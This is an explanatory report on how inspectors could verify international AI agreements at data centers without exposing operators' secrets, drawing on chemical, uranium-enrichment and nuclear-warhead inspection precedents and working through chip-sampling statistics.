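# Separating treaty-relevant from proprietary information at AI facilities

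## What inspectors would need to know and what operators want to keep secret

An international agreement to limit AI would need verification, a way to check that its parties comply. Most proposals focus on data centers, where thousands of specialized chips train and run AI models. Data centers also hold some of the most valuable secrets of the companies and states that run them, so inspectors could use a compliance visit to spy.

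Suppose an agreement caps the size of training runs, and the company that runs a data hall (the operator) declares that the hall has 10,000 chips, all answering customers' questions and none training a new model. An inspector has to find out whether that is true. The hall also holds a finished model that took months to train and the files of a bank that rents part of the space. An inspector who saw only the outside of the cabinets would learn almost nothing, while one who could open anything could probably check the declaration but could also leave with a copy of the model.

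The usual compromise is managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits. The inspected side may cover or withhold sensitive things, but it must still show whether it is complying. Treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons already rely on managed access.

How far the limits go is partly a political choice. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were useful because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each visit gave the inspectors a chance to spy. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

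### Inside a data hall

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. A high-end one performs on the order of 10^15 operations a second. Technicians mount the chips in servers and stack the servers in racks, metal cabinets about the height of a person. Very fast links connect the chips within a server or rack, and optical cables connect the racks. The cluster topology is the pattern of which chips connect to which and at what speed. Each chip uses roughly one to two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, so 10,000 chips need ten to twenty megawatts, about as much as a small town.

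Two other parts, the scheduler and storage, matter to an inspector but are harder to see. The scheduler is the software that assigns jobs to chips, and it logs which chips each job used, when it ran, and how it ended. Storage holds the training data, the code, customers' files, and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training.

The chips do two kinds of AI work, training and inference. In training, a model processes a batch of data, then a program measures the error in its outputs and adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. This repeats many thousands of times. When training is spread over thousands of chips, they have to exchange results at nearly every step, so the traffic between them is heavy and regular. Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a user. The weights stay fixed, each copy of the model needs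 only a few chips or racks, and the copies exchange little data with one another.

Most chips that run AI can also train it, as MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart notes. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that expects powerful AI built under current conditions to kill everyone, and wants states to be able to agree on a halt.) Inspectors therefore can't confirm from the hardware alone that an operator uses its chips only for inference, as declared. Modern training makes the two uses even harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model first writes many trial answers, which is inference, and the program then changes the model's weights according to how well the answers scored.

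### What operators protect

| Secret | Where it sits | Who might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Storage; chip memory while the model runs | Rival developers and foreign states, which could run the model without paying to train it and could strip out its safeguards |
| Code | Storage; programs loaded on the chips | Rivals hoping to save years of engineering; attackers looking for flaws |
| Training data and records of use | Storage | Rivals; copyright holders preparing a lawsuit; anyone after the personal details in it |
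| Customer workloads | Whatever part of the hall the customer rents | The customer's competitors; intelligence services, if the customer is a bank or a ministry |
| Training methods | Settings, records of failed runs, the memory of the staff | Rival developers, who could skip the failures |

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. A copy of a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

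Training methods present the opposite problem, since no single file contains them. They consist of a great many choices about which data to use, in what order and with what settings, together with the knowledge of what the developer tried and dropped. A visitor could pick some of this up without opening a file. A bare list of jobs, with dates and sizes, would show how many small trials came before the big run and how long the operator went on adjusting the model afterwards. (Researchers disagree about whether summary figures are safe to hand over.)

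Facts about hardware are less sensitive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mainly at the policy institute RAND, separates declarations of who owns which chips from declarations of what the chips did. Records of what the chips did contain an AI company's core property, its weights and algorithms. A competitor would gain little directly from ownership records. An enemy could use them to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union took the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

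Some of the secrets may belong to a government. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues plan for a bad case in which armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a future treaty has to cover. An operator doing that work could not decide on its own to disclose it, even to clear itself of suspicion.

### Four kinds of rule

How much of this an inspector needs access to depends on what the agreement forbids. Baker and colleagues list nine hypothetical rules, from regular safety tests to the sharing of models between countries. Four kinds of rule are enough to examine the question of secrecy: a cap on chips, a cap on the size of a training run, a requirement that only approved models run, and a ban on certain uses.

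To verify a cap on chips or computing capacity, an inspector needs to know the number and type of chips, since capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each. The inspector also needs some assurance that nobody has tampered with the chips or is keeping more of them elsewhere, but doesn't need to know what the chips compute. MIRI describes inspectors who count chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras, much as inspectors did under the START nuclear treaties, and judges that states could start almost at once with present technology. Harack and colleagues explain that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical. The hard part of enforcing a cap is finding undeclared chips outside the inspected facility.

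**A cap on the size of a training run.** Size here means the total number of arithmetic operations, and an inspector can get at it through the hardware:

operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of its top speed that a chip actually achieves. If 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, run for 90 days at 40 percent utilization, they perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. An inspector checking this run against a treaty cap of 10^26 does not need to know the utilization, because even at 100 percent the chips could have done only 7.8 × 10^25. If the run lasts 120 days, the maximum rises to 1.04 × 10^26, just over the cap, although the true figure is still only about 4.1 × 10^25. The operator must then show that it complied by giving some evidence of its utilization, which is a measure of how good its engineers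 are. Operators would therefore have to disclose less under a cap with plenty of room than under a tight one.

Developers often calculate the same total from the model and its data, counting about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. This method would give the inspector the model's size and the amount of data, which operators prefer to keep secret. The hardware method reveals neither, but the inspector must then determine which chips worked together on one job and whether that job was training. An operator could cut a forbidden run into several permitted ones, each starting from the last one's checkpoint, or spread it over several sites. MIRI warns that watching only the large data centers gives cheaters a reason to spread training over several sites, and Harack and colleagues assume that doing so will lose little efficiency.

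Daley's model agreement between the United States and China is a milder version of this rule. Each side must declare in advance any run above a threshold and let the other monitor it, but the agreement sets no cap. A joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for managed access when the evidence looked wrong. The secretariat would have to make the same measurement as an inspector enforcing a cap.

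**A requirement that only approved models run** means the inspector has to establish that the weights on the chips are the ones that were tested and approved. Measuring the quantity of computing can't show this. The inspector can check the weights without seeing them by using a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes, and comparing the running model's fingerprint with a list of approved ones. The inspector must still be sure that the fingerprint came from the model the chips are really running, and that the operator did not submit a weaker model for testing, a trick that MIRI mentions. Operators also adjust their models often, sometimes for a single customer, and each adjustment produces a fingerprint that is not on the list. The operator must then either submit every version for approval or show what it changed, which would bring the inspector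 closer to its methods than it would like.

**A ban on certain uses.** An approved model on declared chips may help one user with a novel and another with a pathogen. The weights are identical in both cases, and an inspector can learn little from the power draw. The difference is in what the users typed and what the model answered. At a minimum, the inspector needs a reliable yes or no on whether the use is forbidden, for every exchange or for a fair sample of them. A person or machine has to read the text to determine this, and much of that text belongs to customers who never agreed to inspection.

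As treaty rules become more specific, inspectors need to know more about what the hardware is running. They still need to check everything a less specific rule would require, because a list of approved models is of little use if the facility has an undeclared second hall.

Operators may still prefer the finer rules, even though checking compliance requires someone to look at their work. A cap on chips restricts a hospital's research as much as a weapons project. Baker and colleagues make a similar complaint about American export controls, which are aimed at military users but also keep high-end chips from harmless users in over a dozen countries. They argue that a seller could sell more chips abroad if it could verify how they were being used.

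Inspectors may not yet be able to check compliance without exposing operators' secrets. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data center computations as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even then.

### Checking what is declared and what is not

Baker and colleagues offer the most orderly account of what verification has to achieve. They started from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, and reworked it for AI. In their terms, which come from computer security, the operator or its government is the "prover" and the inspector the "verifier." The prover declares its large computing clusters and what it used them for. The verifier then has four things to check:

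- **1A:** the declared uses really happened as declared. An operator who trained a model in March and reported a month of inference fails here.
- **1B:** the declared uses obey the rules. An operator might report honestly that it released a model without the required approval, and hope that nobody notices.
- **2A:** the declared clusters did nothing else. If the declared jobs account for only 60 percent of the chips' working time, the inspector has to ask about the rest.
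- **2B:** there are no undeclared clusters, whether in a corner of a known data center or in a warehouse somewhere else.

If all four hold, no large-scale violation can have taken place. "Large-scale" means thousands of high-end chips working for several months, and the framework offers no reliable assurance below that scale. It therefore suits a cap on training runs much better than a ban on dangerous uses, which may need very few chips once a model is trained.

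The four rules rely on different parts of the scheme. A cap on chips relies mostly on 2B. A cap on training runs also requires 1A and 2A, so that the inspector can tell what kind of job ran and whether the hours add up. Rules on approved models and banned uses require the more demanding kind of 1B check, in which someone must test a model or examine data.

A cheat who understands the scheme will attack its weakest part. If inspectors would catch a violation nine times in ten under three of the headings but three times in ten under the fourth, their chance of catching such a cheat is about three in ten, and spending more on the three strong headings does not improve it. Baker and colleagues add that an operator could commit small violations under several headings that together amount to a large one. They propose setting the threshold for each check well below the limit in the rule, for instance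 at half of it.

A full declaration includes weights, code, training data and records of use. Baker and colleagues propose having computers examine this material so that inspectors do not have to see it. Both sides would first confirm that the computers were secure, and almost nothing could come out except a verdict such as pass or fail. The inspector could also keep the tests secret, so that the operator could not prepare a model to pass them. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried an early form of this in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software. But Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable, which is a serious flaw when the likely attacker is a state.

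Daley doubts that better tools will simply reduce the problem. Better analysis lets an inspector detect more from the same records, but also infer more that is irrelevant to the treaty. If the operator then shares less, more doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access.

### Where diplomacy stands

No treaty of this kind exists. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but neither government has published inspection terms. Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" would let independent experts check how developers manage risk (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), but it doesn't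 specify who may enter a facility or what they may see. The US government planned to press the other G20 countries not to set up new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026).

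## How chemical plants, centrifuge halls and warheads are inspected without giving away secrets

No AI treaty has inspection terms yet, but arms inspectors have worked for decades at sites where the hosts have secrets to protect. At a chemical plant, the host covers sensitive items and shows the rest. In a uranium enrichment hall, inspectors may look at the pipes but not inside the centrifuges. Almost everything inside a nuclear warhead is secret, so physicists have designed instruments meant to reveal only whether it is genuine.

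### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, and its members accept inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Most visits are routine checks of plants that a country has declared. A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not. Part X of the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the rules for challenge inspections, including detailed rules on managed access.

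The inspected state must allow "the greatest degree of access" it can, subject to any constitutional limits on searches and interference with property. It may take measures needed to protect national security, but may not use them to hide a violation. Inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable and use only those they need to resolve the suspicion. They may not seek or record information that is clearly unrelated to the suspected violation, and may not keep any they come across. Nobody from the accusing or accused country can serve on the team.

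Before the inspectors go in, the state can point out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. It may then:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers and electronics;
- log off computers and turn off instruments that display data;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals, or the substances they break down into, are present;
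- have the inspectors pick a set number or percentage of buildings to enter, or of rooms within a sensitive building;
- in exceptional cases, let only individual inspectors into certain parts of the site.

The limit on sample analysis protects the plant's recipes. A full analysis could show a rival which ingredients and catalysts the plant uses, while a search for listed chemicals shows only whether each one is present.

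Random selection lets the host keep most of its rooms closed, because the host can't know in advance which ones the inspectors will choose. Suppose a building has 20 rooms and the host is doing banned work in two of them. Inspectors who open five rooms at random have about a 45 percent chance of finding at least one. To get above 90 percent, they would have to open 14, leaving only six closed. The method is much better at catching a violation that takes up half the building than one confined to a room or two.

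If the host covers or closes something, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that the thing is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of the cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Without this duty, a host that was cheating could cover anything incriminating.

No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection, so the evidence on how well these rules work comes from rehearsals and routine visits. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports that British officials, after rehearsals at government sites, concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access, as long as the staff prepared it carefully. They also found that inspectors became suspicious of hosts who seemed too helpful, because the inspectors felt they were being led. Tucker thought a real inspection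 was unlikely to turn up filled munitions and would more likely reveal a pattern of discrepancies that strongly suggested a violation.

The UK National Authority (UKNA), the government office that escorts inspectors in Britain, gives companies similar advice for routine inspections in its guide, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The guide recommends that a company work out beforehand which of its confidential business information is irrelevant to the inspection. The company can protect that information with most of the measures above, or edit a document before an inspector reads it. But UKNA tells companies to do this sparingly, since a plant that routinely covers things will look guilty and face more questions. If inspectors can't see enough to rule out the most dangerous chemicals, they may record an "uncertainty," which suggests to every other member that the country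 isn't complying. In Britain the company could also face prosecution.

Much of what the inspectors see is commercially sensitive. At plants that handle listed chemicals, they check that nothing is missing by working out a mass balance, which accounts for what the plant bought, made, used, sold, threw away and lost. For this they need invoices, delivery notes and production records. They also look for indirect signs, such as unusual air filtration or the medicines kept in the first-aid room, presumably because workers making nerve agent would want an antidote nearby.

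A cover can't protect records that the inspectors have to read, so their protection depends on how everyone handles the information. Plant staff take any samples while the inspectors watch, and the samples are analyzed on site if possible. The company reads the draft report and can ask for changes where it contains business secrets. At the end, British officials check that the inspectors have erased their hard drives and are taking no documents away without the plant's consent. Unauthorized disclosure is a crime under British law. Britain has about ten inspections a year, and UKNA reports that most end without an incident or an unresolved issue. That is decent evidence that companies can tolerate the system, but it doesn't show how many cheats the inspections would catch.

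### Centrifuge halls

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need a few percent, and bombs usually need around 90. Enrichment plants raise the share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed in centrifuges. Each centrifuge separates the isotopes only slightly, so plants connect many in a cascade, where each stage passes gas to the next.

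Governments and companies guard the design of the centrifuge because anyone who learned it could build a plant. But an operator could make bomb material with the same centrifuges by connecting several cascades in series, or feeding enriched gas back in at the start, and drawing off the product at an undeclared point. The signs of this would be in the pipes and gas outside the centrifuges.

Access to the centrifuge halls was still disputed. In an interview for *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, part of a training series from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a former negotiator for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recalled that the plant at Almelo in the Netherlands refused to let inspectors into the hall. They could work outside it, but from there they could not give assurance that the plant wasn't enriching uranium to a higher level. Such disputes delayed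 a standard approach for more than a decade, according to Walker's *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017).

The project in Walker's title brought together the IAEA, Euratom (the European nuclear agency) and six countries with an interest in centrifuges. In February 1983 they settled on a small number of unannounced visits to the halls, combined with checks outside them. They also agreed on a "go/no-go" measurement, described in *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*. It shows whether the gas is enriched to less than 20 percent, the upper limit for low-enriched uranium, so the inspector doesn't need the exact figure.

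*Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) describes the visits. Inspectors typically visit 4 to 14 times a year and ask to be in the hall within two hours of giving notice, which leaves an operator little time to undo illicit piping. They look for undeclared equipment that could add or remove uranium, and for cascades joined in series. They also measure radiation through the pipe walls and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. The IAEA's rules provide for gas samples from the hall too, but operators seldom allow them, so inspectors sample elsewhere or rely on the wipes.

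The inspectors compare the piping with an album of reference photographs to spot changes. The album is full of secrets, so it stays at the plant in an enclosure that both the IAEA and the national authorities have sealed. Plants generally don't allow surveillance cameras in the halls. Durst and colleagues stress that inspectors do not need the internal details of the rotors, bearings and housings. The casing of each centrifuge hides these anyway.

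Later IAEA guidance, *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019), makes the division more explicit by sorting activities in the hall into those that inspectors carry out, those they may watch, and those the operator should conceal. A plant can lay out a fixed route from which inspectors see the pipes they need to see but no sensitive equipment. The IAEA prefers to keep inspectors out of sensitive spots, and accepts covers such as curtains only where that isn't enough.

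Designers of new plants can make inspection easier by color-coding the pipes and running them overhead in plain view. Where a pipe has to pass through a closed space, it should run unbroken, without valves, so that nobody can tap it there. Durst and colleagues also advise designers to hide instrument displays that would reveal process conditions.

At some plants, the IAEA also compares the declared output with the most a plant of that capacity could have produced. An inspector could similarly compare a declared training run with the most computation the chips could have performed.

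The pipes that connect centrifuges are the closest parallel to the cables that connect AI chips. A centrifuge looks the same whether the plant is making reactor fuel or bomb material, just as a chip looks the same in training and inference. In both cases, an inspector can learn more about the purpose from the connections than from the machines. A large training run needs fast links among all its chips, so by tracing the cables an inspector could estimate the largest training job that a hall can run efficiently, without opening a server.

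The comparison between centrifuge piping and chip networks has limits. Rerouting gas means moving pipes, which takes tools and time, but data passes through switches, so a technician can regroup chips in software without touching a cable. Permanent links among all the chips would also prove little about intent, since an operator may want a hall that can switch between training and inference.

If the piping is misleading, centrifuge inspectors can also measure the enrichment of the gas, which will still reveal what the plant is producing. Uranium traces can stay on surfaces long after the gas has gone. Chips keep no such trace of past jobs, so once the operator has cleared their memory, the only evidence left is in records that the operator usually maintains.

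### Warheads

Nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia have mostly avoided inspecting warheads. *Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Yan and Glaser, 2015) explains that these treaties limit missiles and other delivery vehicles and count the warheads indirectly. A future treaty might limit the warheads themselves, including those in storage. Inspectors would then have to confirm that an object in a container is a real warhead, because a state could hand over a dummy for dismantling and keep the weapon.

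Every warhead gives off radiation that depends on what it contains and how its parts are arranged. A measurement detailed enough to expose a convincing fake would also reveal a lot about the warhead's design.

The usual answer is an information barrier, a closed box containing a detector and a computer. The detector measures the object, and the computer analyzes the result and turns on a green or red light. The inspector sees only the light. The host must be sure that the box can't leak anything, for instance through a hidden transmitter, and the inspector must be sure that the light reflects a genuine measurement. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) calls the first problem certification and the second authentication. Authentication is hard because the box will probably stay with the host between visits, and the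 host might tamper with it. The more electronics the box contains, the harder it is for either side to be confident in it.

The two sides also have to decide what the box should look for. They can check attributes, which are general properties that any warhead ought to have. *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* (Kane, Lemley and colleagues, 2000) lists six that negotiators had considered: whether the object contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, whether its mass exceeds a minimum, whether enough is known about when it was last purified, whether it is an oxide, and whether it sits fairly symmetrically in the container.

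For each attribute, the two sides have to agree on an acceptable range. The ranges have to be wide because warheads differ so much and because negotiating precise ones would give away secrets. Kane and colleagues conclude that objects that aren't weapons could pass. Glaser and colleagues add that once the thresholds are set, the host knows exactly which tricks will go undetected. A cap on training compute is also an attribute check (is the total below 10^26 operations?), so an operator who knows the number can plan around it.

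The alternative is to match each object against a template, a recorded measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The two sides don't need to agree on any values, because the values stay inside the box. The tolerances can be tight, since each type of warhead has its own template. Kane and colleagues note that a template could even include the dimensions of the parts, which are far too sensitive for an attribute check.

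*Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes an American system that uses a template of 16 numbers, each a measure of gamma radiation in one energy band. It builds on an earlier system that workers at Pantex, where the United States assembles and dismantles its warheads, have used since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in closed containers. The work at Pantex is the best practical evidence for templates, although the plant was checking its own country's material, so nobody there had a reason to cheat.

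In a treaty, the first measurement, which serves as the template, would have to come from a real warhead. If the host supplied a dummy instead, every matching dummy would pass. Kane and colleagues suggest measuring weapons deployed at bases, on the assumption that at least some of those weapons must work. The two sides would then have to store the template so that neither could alter it alone.

Checking a rule that only approved models may run works much like a template check, with the fingerprint of the approved weights as the template. Researchers have also tried matching a chip's power use against a recorded reference. But a model needs a new template after every adjustment, whereas warheads of one type stay the same for years.

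#### A measurement that never contains the secret

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted to do without the closed box. They explain their idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to convince Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, picking a large random number for each pair and putting that many marbles in each bucket. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts them. If every pair matches, he can be fairly sure the tenth does too, because he would have missed a single rigged pair only one time in ten.

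Alice now empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob counts the marbles in each bucket. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number of marbles. But Bob doesn't know how many marbles the buckets held before, so he can't work out how many came from the bags.

To apply this to warheads, the researchers replaced the buckets with detectors and the marbles with neutrons. A beam of neutrons passes through the object and lands on a grid of detectors, which would ordinarily produce something like an X-ray image. In the 2012 design, each detector keeps only three binary digits of its count, or a number from 0 to 7, and begins from a secret random number. Suppose a detector begins at 5 and the neutrons add 4. The count runs past 7 and starts again from 0, so that the detector shows

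(5 + 4) mod 8 = 1

An inspector who reads 1 learns nothing about the 4, because the starting number could have been anything. The host also places a twin detector, which starts at 5, behind the reference warhead. If the two objects are alike, the twin will also end up at about 1, and when the inspector subtracts one grid from the other, only statistical noise will remain. In simulations, removing 800 grams of plutonium from the test object or replacing the plutonium with lead left a visible pattern.

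Glaser, Barak and Goldston published a later version in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), and Glaser (2015) described the steps in a talk at Los Alamos. The host loads two sets of detectors with a negative of the reference warhead's image. The inspector randomly chooses which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object being tested. A genuine warhead fills in the negative, leaving a uniform gray image.

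To pass off a dummy, a host would have to load one set with a negative of the dummy. Half the time, the inspector would put that set behind the real warhead and would see the mismatch. A cheating host therefore has a 1 in 2 chance of surviving the first round and a 1 in 32 chance of surviving five, which is the basis for Glaser's figure of 95 percent confidence after the fifth round.

Researchers have since tested a related technique on arrangements of aluminum and steel cubes. Popular Science's *How To Detect Nuclear Warheads Without Revealing Their Secrets* reports that it could distinguish the right arrangement from wrong ones without revealing the pattern. Inspectors would still need one warhead that both sides accept as genuine to serve as the first template. The *Nature* paper suggests that the same approach could compare other kinds of confidential data. Cryptographers invented zero-knowledge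 proofs for digital information long before anyone applied them to warheads, and some now hope to use them for AI computations.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

An operator could copy most of the chemical treaty's measures in a data hall. It could cover the labels on the racks, log off the screens and let inspectors choose a few racks at random. This would protect anything a visitor might see, but an AI developer's most valuable secrets are mostly not visible, and neither is the evidence inspectors need. Inspectors need records and signals to find out what the chips have been doing, and covering the machines doesn't change what can be inferred from that data. A job log also reveals the developer's earlier trials, and a power trace that helps to tell training from inference may reveal something about the model.

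Daley's section "The Signal and the Secret Travel Together" draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one state can also show it the other's weak points. The builders of an enrichment plant could largely keep the evidence inspectors needed apart from the secrets, with the secrets inside the centrifuge casings and the evidence in the pipes outside. A job log at an AI facility has no such physical separation.

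Chemical inspectors do read sensitive records, however, which suggests that an AI inspector could read a job log on site and leave without a copy. How well that would work depends on what the inspector remembers, since memories can't be erased. Remembering a chemical company's sales figures is mildly useful, but an inspector who remembers that a leading developer tried a method three times and gave it up could save a competitor months of work.

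Another difficulty is that chips are general-purpose. A laboratory can identify sarin in a sample, and an instrument can detect that uranium is enriched above 20 percent. A forbidden training run leaves no substance behind, and it uses the same arithmetic as a permitted one. Under the chemical treaty, the OPCW also inspects some plants that make no listed chemicals, because their general-purpose equipment could make them. But inspectors there can still test for the chemicals themselves.

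Three researchers published a list of such differences in June 2026, after a workshop at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that drew on a database of 33 arms control treaties. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, see three places where the analogy falls short:

- **Dual use.** Sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model and a cyberweapon. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, when some of their predecessors only had to establish whether a substance was present.
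- **Pay.** Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million, and the people best able to inspect those companies are the people the companies would like to hire.
- **Speed.** The chemical treaty's inspection procedures date from 1997 and still largely work, because chemical weapons haven't changed much. AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, and inspectors would have to keep revising their methods.

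Pay matters for secrecy as well as recruitment. An inspector who understands a training log well enough to detect cheating could also profit from what it contains, and may be working for a rival two years later. Rapid change makes managed access especially difficult, because the two sides must agree in advance on what is sensitive and what is evidence. Reinforcement learning has already blurred the line between training and inference, and an agreement written before it became common might have drawn that line in the wrong place.

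Andersson Sundén and colleagues would make continuous remote monitoring the main safeguard and send inspectors mainly when something looked odd. They would also have unusual computing activity trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because governments are reluctant to accuse one another. No government has used the chemical treaty's challenge inspections, which supports their point about reluctance.

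Daley adds that some nuclear agreements rested on rough parity, with each side able to destroy the other, whereas a lead in AI might turn into a lasting monopoly. If so, the leading country would have much less reason to admit inspectors.

Warhead research is the best reply to the argument that AI is different because its evidence and secrets are mixed together. They are completely mixed in a warhead, which has no harmless outer part for an inspector to examine. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010), a joint project between a nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons, still studied how to give inspectors managed access to highly sensitive facilities and weapon components. A careless inspection could spread knowledge of how to build a bomb, a risk at least as serious as those in a data center. The zero-knowledge design shows that an inspector can, in principle, compare two secret objects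 and learn only whether they match.

That reply is strongest for rules on approved models, where the inspector has to check whether two models are the same. It helps less with a cap on training or a ban on certain uses. A warhead stays still while detectors count neutrons, but a training run can last for months and involve thousands of chips, and the inspector has no reference run to compare it with. Also, no treaty has ever relied on the warhead methods. The treaties that worked counted missiles, which are large, hard to hide and much less secret than the warheads they carry, and the closest equivalent to a missile in a data center is a chip.

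## Counting chips and tracing cables in a data center

The simplest inspection of a data center is a count of its chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) describes such inspections among ten ways of detecting a forbidden data center or training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) works out the details more fully.

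Each country first lists its AI data centers and the chips in them, and updates the list when a chip's owner or location changes. Inspectors then visit the data centers and look for a random sample of the listed chips. They check each chip's serial number against the list, confirm that the chip is a permitted type, and look for signs of tampering.

A visit shows only what was in the hall that day, so an operator with two sites could truck chips from one to the other before each count. If visits are too rare to catch this, Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors install their own cameras and help monitor the fences and doors, as inspectors did at missile factories under the START treaty. Wasil and colleagues suggest stationing inspectors permanently at some sites. They also cite the numbered seals that nuclear inspectors put on containers, which show whether anyone has opened the container.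 Inspectors could seal a rack after checking it and look only at the seal next time, but technicians would have to break the seal to replace failed chips.

Camera footage of a data hall may expose information that a chip count doesn't, such as what is on the technicians' screens and how often parts fail. Scher and Thiergart want the cameras to focus on the chips, where they are needed to show that nobody removes, adds or modifies any.

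A successful inspection shows that the declared chips are present, of the right type and apparently unaltered. It doesn't show what they are computing. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need activity logs from the chips to detect an unauthorized training run. A count also can't rule out undeclared chips at another site. Scher and Thiergart would address this by tracking new chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. But companies have already sold millions of AI chips, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of where they went.

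Chips could also report their location. Servers in known places would send a chip a signal and time the reply, which limits how far away the chip can be. This would reveal only the chip's general location, and nobody would have to enter the building. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but a state that extracted the key could have another device answer in the chip's place. Nvidia's H100 chip has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined state.

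### How many chips to check

Suppose that a share *p* of the chips is wrong, meaning that they are missing, altered or of an undeclared type. A chip picked at random is fine with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such chips are all fine with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one wrong chip is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1 percent of the chips are wrong and the inspectors check 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The number of checks rises quickly as the discrepancy gets smaller:

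| Share of chips that are wrong | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Inspectors who check 300 chips are about as likely to notice that 1 percent are missing in a hall of 100,000 chips as in one of 10,000. But 1 percent is 100 chips in a hall of 10,000 and 10,000 chips in a country with a million, enough to fill a large hall. To have the same chance of noticing 100 missing chips in a million, inspectors would need to check about 30,000.

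The number of racks that can stay closed depends on how the inspectors choose which chips to check. Some current racks hold 72 chips, so a hall with 10,000 chips has about 140 racks. If the inspectors pick 300 individual chips at random, they will have to open all but about 15 racks. At a site with 100,000 chips, checking 300 random chips would leave about four-fifths of the racks closed.

Inspectors could open fewer racks by choosing five at random and checking all 360 chips inside. This works about as well if the wrong chips are scattered around the hall. But an operator who expects this method can put all 100 wrong chips in two racks, leaving inspectors only a 7 percent chance of opening either one. The less intrusive method is much easier to cheat. If a chip's digital key were secure, inspectors could use the key to identify the chip over a cable and leave the rack closed. Otherwise,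 the operator will have to accept a brief look inside many racks, which exposes the hardware but none of the data.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize every altered chip they check. If they miss half of them, they need about 600 checks instead of 300. A sample drawn from the declared list can't reveal chips that aren't on it, so inspectors should also pick random positions in the hall and check what is there. As with the choice of rooms at a chemical plant, the operator must not know the picks in advance.

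### What outsiders can already see

Some of the information in a declaration is already public or easy to estimate. Wasil and colleagues note that commercial satellites can resolve objects less than a meter across, enough to pick out specialized cooling units and deliveries of equipment. Infrared images can show the heat the chips give off. Building permits and grid connections also help in estimating how much electricity a site can use.

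An outsider can roughly estimate the number of chips at an AI site from evidence of how much power it can draw. If that evidence suggests 1,000 megawatts, and each chip needs one to two kilowatts, the site can power roughly half a million to a million chips.

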